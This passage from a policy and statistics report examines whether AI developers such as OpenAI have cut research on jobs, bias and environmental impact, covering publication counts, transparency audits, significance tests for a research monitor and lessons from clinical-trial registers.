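Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training language models to follow instructions. The paper has about 13,000 citations, and all its authors worked at OpenAI. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total from about 17,700 to more than 30,000. If the database left out such a widely cited paper, it could easily omit a report on rural users that has hardly any citations.

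Collecting publications directly from company websites avoids some of these gaps but creates others. For *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's list of publications, then used one of Google's models to identify those about safety from their titles. The share of safety posts seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling sharply at Anthropic.

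A reader then pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work, and listed 15 posts that appeared only there. Against a total of 86, 15 posts are enough to change the trend considerably, and Finke agreed that the count needed a second version. A count of Anthropic's economic research could miss work in the same way, since a company can start a new website for one team at any time.

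Finke also acknowledged that the three companies' publications aren't equivalent. OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does, and DeepMind's list contains research papers rather than company news. Another reader made the more basic objection that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the share of published work that concerns safety is weak evidence of how they divide their staff and computing power. This objection applies equally to societal-impact research. Strauss and colleagues' figure of 17% is a share of what the companies chose to release.

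Even when a database eventually adds a paper, the delay can look like a decline in research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers to find out how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They had to leave out the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest AI conferences, because the official proceedings were not yet available. When Silva and Oduro later collected the papers from those two conferences, they accounted for 43% of the 2025 papers in their dataset. A count of the papers in databases in late 2025 would therefore have appeared to show a sharp drop in every kind of research.

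Deng and colleagues' figures could mislead a careless reader in the same way. They found 49 studies from 2024 but only 21 from 2025, because their search ended in August 2025.

The counts also miss research because of where it appears. Much of the work on the disputed subjects since 2024 was not published as conference papers. OpenAI released *How People Use ChatGPT* as an economics working paper and put its Signals data and its framework for jobs on its own website. Google posted its energy study as a preprint in August 2025, too late for Strauss and colleagues or Markus and colleagues to count it. The three largest counts include none of these publications, which are among the most important on the subject.

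### Small numbers and broad categories

Silva and Oduro, unusually, use narrow categories for some of the disputed subjects. They found 58 papers on labour and data work, which can include the conditions of people who label data, and 33 on environmental and societal impact. Together, these made up 91 of more than 69,000 papers over six years. Almost two thirds of the ethics papers were about fairness and discrimination or about privacy. Research on energy use was so rare that it could disappear completely without noticeably changing the overall share of ethics papers.

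Silva and Oduro checked their classifications by giving samples of the papers to a second AI model. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a concern was important enough in a paper to count. One of the researchers then reviewed the 131 cases where the models disagreed on any of the main labels, and sided with the original model in 96 of them. Errors on that scale can't explain a 38-fold rise in safety papers, but they matter for the environmental category, which has only five or six papers a year. Moving two of those papers to a different category could turn a rise into a fall.

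The problem is worse for a single company. OpenAI's 64 papers amount to about one a month on all aspects of generative AI. If one or two a year concerned effects on society, a year without any could easily be due to chance.

None of the large counts has a category for differences in AI use between men and women, or between cities and the countryside. A paper on the gender gap in ChatGPT use might fall under ethics and bias in Strauss and colleagues' scheme, or it might be excluded at the start if its abstract contained none of the words on their list.

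### The claim of a decline since 2024

Sun's sources described events at OpenAI after April 2024, when Chris Lehane arrived. A count of published papers could test what they said only if it covered several years on either side of that date, separated OpenAI's papers from those of other companies, and distinguished subjects such as jobs and the environment from the rest of AI ethics.

| Count | Period | Separates companies? | Separates jobs and environment? |
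|---|---|---|---|
| Markus and colleagues | 2014–2024 | No | No |
| Strauss and colleagues | 2020 to March 2025 | Yes | No |
| Finke | 2016–2025 | Yes | No |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | No | Yes |

Strauss and colleagues come closest, but their data end less than a year after Lehane joined, and papers from those months would mostly reflect projects that began before he arrived. Silva and Oduro could fairly easily add authors' employers to their data, as Yamauchi and Katsurai did for two conferences, including one of the ten that Silva and Oduro cover. The expanded data would still miss most of OpenAI's economic research, which the company doesn't submit to these conferences.

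A complete count of OpenAI's publications might well show an increase, because of its recent work on ChatGPT users and jobs, but that would not address the economists' complaint that the company favoured good news. If a company replaced two alarming papers with four reassuring ones, its output would double. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to record each paper's findings as well as its topic, and they would still see only the results the company had released.

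## What audits of developers' disclosures show

Developers publish few papers on social impact, but almost every model comes with a technical report, a system card or at least a blog post. An auditor can score these documents against one list of topics and compare companies and years. A company that releases a model without mentioning energy use gets a zero for that topic. Three audits from 2025 point to a decline since 2022 in developers' reporting on environmental impact. Their evidence on bias is weaker, and they hardly cover jobs or most of the other subjects that OpenAI allegedly dropped.

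### Scoring a model on environmental cost

Reuel and colleagues read the documents that accompanied 186 models and scored each model from 0 to 3 in seven categories. A model gets 0 if its documents don't address the category or make only a generic remark about it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough detail about the method to put it in context. They also scored 248 sources published after the models' release, most of them written by outsiders.

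*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies yes or no on each of 100 indicators, based on each company's main model as of May 2025. Three environmental indicators cover the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run.

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) sorted 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025 into three groups by how much their developers disclosed about energy use or emissions. With "direct" disclosure, the developer gave a figure for either. With "indirect" disclosure, the developer published the amount of computing used or released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so outsiders could estimate a figure. The rest had no disclosure.

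These rules can treat the same document very differently:

| What the documents contain | Reuel and colleagues (0–3) | Wan and colleagues (points out of 3) | Luccioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general commitment to sustainability | 0 | 0 | None |
| The type of chip and hours of training | 1 | 0 | Indirect |
| The model's weights, but nothing about training | 0 | 0 | Indirect |
| Tonnes of carbon dioxide from training, without a method | 2 | 1 | Direct |
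| The same figure, with a method | 3 | 1 | Direct |
| A statement that only the cloud provider, which the developer names, has the figures | 0 | Up to 3 | None |

Audits can rate the same disclosure differently. The model card for Meta's Llama 4, for example, puts training emissions at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or zero after counting the clean electricity Meta buys. It also lists 7.38 million hours of chip time and a peak power of 700 watts per chip, which gives an estimate of roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours for training. This would count as direct disclosure under Luccioni and colleagues' rule and score at least 2 on Reuel and colleagues' scale. But Wan and colleagues gave the point for energy only to IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, so Meta got one point out of three.

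In the last row of the table, Wan and colleagues score environmental transparency by whether a developer says who holds the missing information, so a developer can earn full marks without publishing any figures.

Pairs of annotators gave identical scores in 85% of the cases that Reuel and colleagues double-checked, and in 89% of cases for the index. The scores therefore describe the documents fairly reliably, but they don't measure the quality of the research, because a badly designed bias test can score 3 if the developer describes it fully.

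### Developers compared with outside evaluators

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Much of this gap comes from the study's method. A developer gets a zero for every category its release documents leave out, while a university's paper on bias isn't given zeros for the other six categories. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, and peer reviewers usually require authors to describe their methods.

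Developers scored zero in 873 of 1,302 possible cases (186 models times seven categories) because their release documents did not cover the category. Excluding these cases would make the comparison fairer, but developers' average score in the other 429 was about 1.7, still well below the outsiders' average.

Outsiders mostly study what they can test with access to the model. The dataset, in which each entry covers one model in one source, has 1,388 third-party entries on sensitive content such as hate speech, 465 on bias and 154 on environmental impact. It has none on the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, which developers covered for only 8% of models. The argument that outsiders can do the research better is much weaker for labelling work than for bias, because outsiders depend on what the company and its contractors reveal about whom they hired and what they paid.

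### Environmental and bias reporting since 2022

Reuel and colleagues give average scores by quarter. Combining them into years gives the following averages for reports at release:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Labelling and moderation work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
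| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Environmental reporting fell the most. Reuel and colleagues say the decline came after the third quarter of 2023, but their averages show larger drops at the start of 2023 and the start of 2025. Bias reporting fell less, and in the third quarter of 2025 it reached its highest level since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the high level could be due to chance.

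The mix of developers also changed. Universities and nonprofits report more about environmental costs than companies do, so the average would fall if companies released a growing share of the models, even if no developer changed how much it reported. Comparing a company with its own past avoids this problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

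The next table compares four frontier developers. The bias and environment scores are averages over all of a company's models in the sample, and the last two columns are the company's total scores out of 100 in the transparency index.

| Company | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Index 2024 | Index 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 47 | 41 |
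| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 49 | 35 |

Anthropic has published awkward findings about jobs and its own users, but it reported nothing on environmental costs with any of its nine models. OpenAI's average score of 0.29 is about 5 points out of a possible 51. OpenAI never had much environmental reporting to cut, so a low score in 2025 is poor evidence that Chris Lehane's arrival in 2024 changed anything.

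Luccioni and colleagues also found a peak in 2022, when developers released direct environmental figures for 10% of notable models. Developers released no such figures between 2010 and 2018, and disclosure fell again after the peak as more models became commercial products. The two audits draw on many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent audits would be. Even in 2022, nine out of ten notable models had no direct figure, so most developers had never adopted the practice and can't have abandoned it later.

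Luccioni and colleagues also looked at which models people use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure processed 84% of the text handled by OpenRouter's 20 most popular models, while a model with direct figures processed only 2%. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of ChatGPT users, but OpenAI's release documents gave ChatGPT users no better information.

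### Why the transparency index fell

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also states that transparency declined in 2025, but it presumably relies on the same index, which HAI researchers helped to create.

Most of the 17-point fall comes from scoring different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49, down from about 55, so only about 6 points of the fall reflect lower scores at the same companies. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven all scored lower.

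Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They added 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, such as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and still scored lower.

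Companies also cooperated less. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted submitted a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers drafted reports for the other companies they scored, including Anthropic and Mistral. Reports that companies prepared themselves scored about twice as high, partly because staff can release information that outsiders can't find. The switch to a researcher-drafted report might account for all of Anthropic's five-point drop.

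The best evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs estimated that training its model had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025, it gave no figure for its newer model and referred instead to its computing providers' sustainability programmes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name one in 2025, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out where its electricity comes from.

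In 2025, ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed none of the environmental information the index covers. Companies also disclosed little about what happens after release, meeting 25% of the indicators on usage data and 29% of those on impact. Among the four frontier developers, Anthropic met 60% of the usage data indicators, OpenAI met 20%, and Google and Meta met none.

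"Impact" has a narrow meaning here, though. Six of its seven indicators concern which products use the model and who the customers are, and the seventh is whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits. A developer would therefore earn a point for showing that its model saves office workers an hour a day, but not for finding out how many of them lost their jobs. This is an unfortunate incentive to favour positive findings, since OpenAI's economists complain that the company prefers good news.

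### From disclosures to research agendas

A company may study a subject and leave it out of the documents that auditors read, so a system card that omits the subject doesn't prove that nobody is researching it. Google scored zero on the three environmental indicators in 2025, though in August that year it published a detailed study of the energy used by Gemini prompts. The study didn't count because the indicators cover training, and Wan and colleagues consider figures for a single prompt incomplete. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' later reports tended to be more thorough, and that environmental information on Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out roughly six to eighteen months after the models. Many customers had already chosen a model by then.

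Conversely, an auditor can tick off a subject that a disclosure mentions without learning whether the company is currently working on it. OpenAI's voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025) has a passage on "investment in impact assessment" that calls the company's efforts widely influential, but on jobs it cites only the 2023 paper about the work that language models could affect. On bias, OpenAI describes in general terms how it tests and adjusts its models, but that answer contains no results, so Reuel and colleagues would probably score it 1. The report doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI was working on either subject that spring, although its economists were probably already at work on *How People Use ChatGPT*, which appeared five months later.

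Reuel and colleagues' interviews provide some evidence that when developers don't report research, they haven't done it. One person at a for-profit company said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A university researcher said that businesses worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputation, but that bias fits less easily into their risk management. Others gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff or of meaningful tests.

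These remarks help explain motives but can't establish what any particular company did. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers didn't name any interviewee's employer. The interviewee who talked about product adoption referred to "places like OpenAI and Anthropic", so they may have worked at neither.

Companies gave the index's researchers reasons for withholding information. Google said the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impacts, and that figures on computing could help competitors work out its approach. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. The worry about competitors is reasonable for energy, since anyone who knows the energy used and the type of chip can estimate how much computing went into a model, but it is much less convincing for the pay of data labellers. If Anthropic's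 answer is true, the company has the information and has decided not to publish it, but a standard reply to 27 different questions may be weak evidence that the information exists.

Staying silent about energy use can also harm a company's reputation. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated an estimate of 3 watt-hours per query, or ten times a Google search. The estimate combined an offhand remark about costs by the chairman of Google's parent company with a 2009 figure for searches. Sam Altman of OpenAI later gave a figure for ChatGPT that was about a ninth as high.

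A newer audit covers more of the public record. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for 13 providers. They built on the approach in Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, which recommends that companies share indicators of labour impact, among other information.

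Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more encouraging about jobs than the 2025 audits are about the environment. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect the labour market, and some providers have warned of risks to entry-level workers. But the providers have published no research on the abuse of workers or how they source labour, and they report environmental impacts in different ways. The public still doesn't know how common most harms are.

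Partnership on AI's ratings, such as "moderate" and "limited", are less precise than numerical scores, and its summary gives two different ratings for how most of the field shares usage data. Still, its finding on jobs fits the studies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since 2025. Most of those studies were published separately from any model release, so an audit of system cards would have missed them.

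## How to build a monitor of research agendas

No existing count or audit tracks the disputed subjects at each developer from year to year. A small team could do this with public documents, although it would need several years of data to distinguish most real declines from chance variation. It would also miss every study that a company finished but never made public. Unpublished drug trials created the same problem in medicine, and requiring researchers to register trials before they start partly solved it.

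### Choosing the subjects

The team should publish its list of subjects before collecting any data, so that it can't pick subjects because they declined. A reasonable list would begin with the five subjects that Sun's sources named at OpenAI, which include environmental impact and long-run forecasting. For comparison, the team should add some that nobody has accused OpenAI of dropping, such as AI in schools. A fall in publications confined to the five would fit the accusation better than a fall across all subjects, which might just reflect a shortage of staff.

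Each subject needs a written definition that covers borderline cases. For example, a study of whether ChatGPT recommends lower-paid careers to women concerns both career advice and bias, but a careless coder might also file it under the gender gap in use. The monitor should let a study count under several subjects. Strauss and colleagues allowed only one category per paper, and that rule would leave this study out of either the career advice or the bias series.

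The list should then stay the same. AI Watchman, a system that Dai, Lurie and colleagues built in 2025, repeatedly tests models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and records when the models refuse to write about them. Its developers found that it could detect unannounced changes in company policy. The system tracks refusals rather than research, but it could detect those changes only because it kept testing the same issues.

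### Collecting the documents

OpenAI published much of its recent work on jobs and users on its own website, so a monitor needs more than academic papers.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | Finished studies and their authors | They can appear a year or more after the work |
| Company posts | Studies and data that never become papers | Companies can edit or delete them |
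| System cards | Tests done before a model's release | They rarely cover jobs or inequality |
| Job adverts | Questions a team plans to work on | The company may never fill the job |
| Staff pages and public profiles | Roughly how many people work on a subject | Many staff have no public profile |
| Grant calls | Questions the company wants outsiders to study | They may replace in-house work or add to it |
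| Archived web pages | Questions and teams that have disappeared | Someone must have saved a copy in time |

The count of studies should include only papers, posts and system cards. Adverts, staff pages and grant calls are evidence about plans and resources, so including them would make the total meaningless.

A monitor should start by archiving web pages, which is cheap and can't be done once a page is gone. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 sets of terms and policies from 12 generative-AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. A monitor could do the same for research pages, team pages and job adverts. For example, OpenAI's advert for an economist to build forecasts is undated. If someone had archived such pages in 2024, outsiders would know whether OpenAI wrote the advert before or after Chris Lehane arrived. Pages also disappear when a company redesigns its website, so a monitor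 should ask why a page was removed before reporting the deletion as a finding.

The team then has to remove duplicates, since one study can produce a preprint, a conference paper and a blog post. Strauss and colleagues compared titles and generally kept the peer-reviewed version. Matching titles is harder with company research, because a post often has a different title from the paper it describes. Loose matching could also treat separate studies as duplicates, since two different papers have the main title *How People Use ChatGPT*. It would be safer to give each study a number, list all its versions under it, and date the study by the earliest version.

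### Classifying the studies

A language model can classify thousands of documents by subject in an afternoon, but people need to check its work. Two coders should independently classify a sample without seeing the model's answers, settle their differences, and then compare their results with the model's. Strauss and colleagues don't describe such a check, and their paper names three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places. The team running a monitor should record the exact model it uses, because a new model may classify the same documents differently and create a false trend. When a developer withdraws the old model, the team should reclassify all the earlier documents with its replacement. Using a second model from another company would help answer the objection that OpenAI's software is being used to assess OpenAI's research.

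The percentage of cases in which the model and the coders agree can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents concern societal impact. A model that finds none of them agrees with the coders on 95% of the documents and is useless. A common alternative, Cohen's kappa, allows for agreement by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the model and the coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. In this example, a model that always answers "no" would agree with the coders 95% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0. The team should publish kappa for each subject, along with the share of relevant documents that the model missed. A random sample will contain too few documents on rare subjects. If 1% of documents concern the environment, a sample of 300 will contain about three, so the coders should also read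 documents that a keyword search finds.

Yamauchi and Katsurai limited the work of human coders when they sorted authors' employers into companies and universities. For the employers they couldn't match to a public register, they ran three automatic methods, accepted the answer if all three agreed, and checked only the disagreements by hand. A monitor could do the same with several language models, but it should still check some of the unanimous answers, since models can make the same mistake.

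A classifier that misses one study in five every year does little harm to a trend, but a changing error rate does much more. If the classifier recognises economics papers more reliably than blog posts about the same data, a company that moves from papers to posts will seem to have cut its research. Separate agreement figures for papers and posts would reveal this difference in reliability.

### Publishing the results

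For each subject and company, the monitor should publish the number of studies in the past year, their share of the company's research output, and the time since the latest study. It can give both whole and fractional counts of joint papers. Coders should record whether each study's main result was good or bad news for the company, preferably judging from a summary with the company's name removed.

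A few weeks before publication, the team should send each company its list and ask what is missing and whether any researchers have changed teams. Finke's count of safety posts left out Anthropic's alignment blog, an omission Anthropic could easily have corrected. Companies that reply will tend to look better than those that don't, as they did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the monitor should publish each company's counts from before and after its reply.

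### How large a fall is convincing?

Suppose a team published 12 studies on jobs last year and 5 this year. Even if nobody cut its budget, the number would vary, because one project takes longer than expected and another finishes early. The Poisson distribution describes this variation for events that happen independently at a constant average rate, λ:

> P(k studies in a year) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

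If the team's true rate is 12 studies a year, a year with five or fewer would occur by chance about once in 50 years, so a count that low looks like strong evidence of a cut.

But nobody knows that the true rate was 12. The team might average 9 and have had an unusually good year. A fairer test treats both years as observations and asks how 17 studies would split between them. If the rate hasn't changed, each study is equally likely to fall in either year, as with a coin toss. The chance of 5 or fewer in the second year is:

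> P = [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + … + C(17,5)] ÷ 2^17 = 9,402 ÷ 131,072 = 0.07

Here C(17,5) is the number of ways to choose 5 studies out of 17. A fall from 12 to 5 narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. A monitor that would report a rise just as readily as a fall should double the probability to 0.14.

The same test gives these results for other teams and periods:

| Earlier studies | Later studies | Probability if the rate hasn't changed |
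|---|---|---|
| 4 in one year | 1 in one year | 0.19 |
| 4 in one year | 0 in one year | 0.06 |
| 12 in three years | 3 in three years | 0.02 |
| 12 in one year | 5 in one year | 0.07 |
| 36 in three years | 5 in one year | 0.04 |
| 36 in three years | 15 in three years | 0.002 |

If a team published four studies last year and none this year, the drop could still fail the 5% test. Few developers are likely to produce more than four studies a year on a single subject, so one year's count can rarely show that a developer has cut its research. Counting over longer periods helps, but a monitor that waits three years will report a cut long after most people have lost interest in who made it.

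Small teams also make it hard to rule out a cut. Suppose outsiders knew that a team's true average was four studies a year, and the company then halved it to two. Only a year with no studies would count as a statistically significant fall, and the chance of such a year is about 14%. The monitor would usually report no significant change, which the company could cite as evidence that it had not cut the research.

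The time since the latest study has the same limits. If a team publishes at an average rate of λ studies a year, the chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−λt). A team that averages one study a year on a subject therefore has a 37% chance of publishing none in one year and a 5% chance of publishing none in three. For a subject OpenAI rarely studies, such as urban and rural users, a gap will be weak evidence of a change in its agenda until it has lasted a long time.

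To test whether the share of research changed, rather than the number of studies, the expected split between the two years has to reflect the company's total output. If the company published half as much research of every kind in the second year, about a third of the 17 studies would be expected to fall in that year. The chance of 5 or fewer would then be nearly one half, so the fall from 12 to 5 would be little evidence of a change in priorities, though the public would still get seven fewer studies.

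A monitor that follows five companies on four subjects has 20 series to test. At the 5% level, it would produce one false alarm on average even if no company had changed anything, and if the series are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. With very small teams the risk is lower, because some of the series can't trigger an alarm. One remedy is to divide 5% by 20 and require a probability below 0.0025, but then even a fall from 12 studies to 2 wouldn't trigger an alarm. It would probably be better to treat each alarm as a reason to question the company and to check whether the next year's data confirm it.

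These calculations also assume that studies appear independently, and often they don't. One large survey may produce three papers in the same month, which makes the yearly numbers vary more than a Poisson model predicts. Counting projects or datasets instead of papers would reduce this problem.

### Existing trackers

The closest thing to a public monitor was the Private-Sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (PARAT), which covered publications, patents and staff at hundreds of companies. Its operator shut it down on 11 May 2026 to concentrate on other tools, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT*. Anyone can still download the code and the final dataset, which dates from 14 October 2025.

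Even when PARAT was running, it couldn't have settled the dispute about OpenAI. A November 2025 copy of the tracker's page on the company, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *OpenAI*, lists 166 AI articles since 2015, including 20 on AI safety, but has no category for societal impact. The page gives a growth rate of −11% for OpenAI's AI research, but that covers only 2020 to 2023, before Lehane joined in 2024.

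The delay came from PARAT's sources, some of which run months or years behind, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. The staff numbers, taken from LinkedIn profiles, had not changed since late 2024. PARAT also gave each company on a joint paper full credit, so its totals aren't comparable with fractional counts. However, its practice of marking each year as complete or incomplete is well worth copying, because it helps users avoid mistaking late data for a decline.

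The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks AI developers' safety policies, which come closer to showing their intentions. Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to these policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from early 2026. In one, Google released an improved version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, and the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the evaluations of an earlier model applied. The spokesperson mentioned that Google had carried out further evaluations only after a follow-up question, so anyone monitoring research agendas should also be willing to follow up on a developer's first answer.

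Gallagher also describes how Anthropic published a separate safety framework to comply with a new California law, while keeping its more detailed voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy a commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Someone who monitored only the legally required framework would have missed the change. Research agendas can also be spread over several pages, such as a team's website, a grant call and a job advert.

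Watchtower works because developers have written down their safety commitments, so outsiders can compare those commitments with what developers do. Few developers have done this for societal-impact research, but the Anthropic Institute has published an agenda. A monitor could list the agenda's questions now and check each year which ones Anthropic has answered, changed or removed.

### What medicine learned from unpublished trials

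Even a perfect monitor of publications can't detect withheld results. A company could run 20 studies, release the 10 reassuring ones and appear more productive than a rival that ran 8 and released them all. Psychologists call this the file drawer problem. *In the Literature* (2009), an article in a medical ethics journal, describes the worst case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers.

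Companies seeking approval for a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the FDA has the full list of studies needed to measure this problem. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues used its files in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They looked for journal articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

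| FDA's view of the trial | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive. The published articles made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set of trials did. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative results or journals had rejected them.

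The 11 trials in the middle column are especially relevant to AI developers. They were published, so a count of publications would have included them as normal research. The researchers could detect the distortion only because the FDA's files recorded what each trial was supposed to measure and what it found. A register of AI studies that listed only titles would reveal which studies went unpublished, but not which ones were published with softened findings.

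Medicine has since become more open. Leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law made sponsors report the results of many of them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs in the paper's updated count. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, half the 0.10 for the older drugs. The newer drugs' true effect was 0.24 on that scale.

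Registration may partly explain the better reporting of the newer trials. In the researchers' list of 30 newer trials, every trial with a registry number was published in a journal, though two were reported misleadingly. The five trials marked as unpublished had no registry number, but they all tested the same drug and may have taken place before registration became normal. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and a company may find it harder to leave a trial with 450 patients unpublished than one with 150.

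Compliance with the reporting law is still poor. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register. That figure excludes the earliest human trials and small feasibility studies of devices, which the law doesn't cover. In March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Formindep (2026), a French campaign group, reports a worse record in France. It published a letter citing academic data that sponsors had failed to publish results for 17 of 25 trials that France supervised and whose results were due by November 2025.

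The law provides for penalties. In a letter to one company, the FDA said it could issue a formal notice of noncompliance and then seek a fine. It added that some violations could lead to prosecution. In practice, the FDA mostly sends letters. It wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

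The FDA doesn't publicly track compliance with the rules on reporting clinical trial results, so the Bennett Institute at Oxford does. Its *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, which had data up to 3 November 2026, lists overdue trials by sponsor and the fines the government could have imposed. Such lists may change behaviour. The campaign group UAEM used this one to press 39 sponsors with poor records, and its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that average compliance rose afterwards. Because UAEM chose sponsors that were doing badly, some would probably have improved anyway.

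Drug companies complete and publish research more reliably when the regulator has asked for a particular study. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* that, for nearly nine out of ten drugs, companies completed the further research that the FDA had required or agreed with them at approval, and that they published most of the results. This suggests that a register works best when someone outside the company already knows which results are due and when.

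### A register of company studies

AI developers could keep a similar register for societal-impact research. Whether it is voluntary or mandatory, the register would need rules about what developers enter and when.

| Stage | What the company enters | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Question, subject, data, main measure, planned sample and expected end date | Before researchers open the data |
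| Change | Any new question or measure, with the reason | Within 30 days |
| Early stop | Date, reason and any results so far | Within 30 days |
| Finish | Main result, even if the company also publishes it elsewhere | Within 12 months of the end date |

For a study of AI and the hiring of junior analysts, the entry would list junior hiring as the main measure, along with how many companies the researchers will follow and for how long. If the published paper reported only total employment, readers could see that the measure had changed. If no paper appeared, readers would know the date on which the result became overdue.

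The start of a study is the hardest stage to monitor. A drug trial has a clear beginning that many people witness, because the company has to recruit patients before it can learn anything. An AI developer already has its usage data, so an economist could look at the hiring figures before registering a study, then register it only if they look reassuring. The duty to register should therefore begin when someone asks for access to the data, rather than when they write a formal plan.

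Access requests would also help an independent body, perhaps a university group or an audit firm, check that the register is complete. A company that takes privacy seriously should record who has used its conversation data and why. The inspector could take a random sample of these records and look for matching entries in the register. It could also compare the register with payments to survey firms, which would reveal studies like Meta's Project Mercury with Nielsen. Outsiders who can't see company records could check only that published studies appear in the register, which wouldn't help them find unpublished ones.

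Companies will worry that rivals could learn their plans from the entries. The independent body could publish only the subject and dates, and keep the rest confidential until the result is due. Companies would need a way to apply for more time, but they could abuse it. US trial sponsors can get certificates that delay results by up to two years, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. A two-year delay could make a study of a chatbot worthless, since few people may still be using the version studied.

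The trial registers have other loopholes. US law covers certain trials of drugs and devices but leaves out most trials of surgical techniques or talking treatments. A developer could exploit a similar gap by calling its research "product analytics". The definition should therefore depend on the research question, so that any analysis of how a product affects users' jobs or wellbeing counts, whichever team does it. This would cover many routine product tests, so the register would need a minimum study size to keep companies from burying the important studies under thousands of trivial ones.

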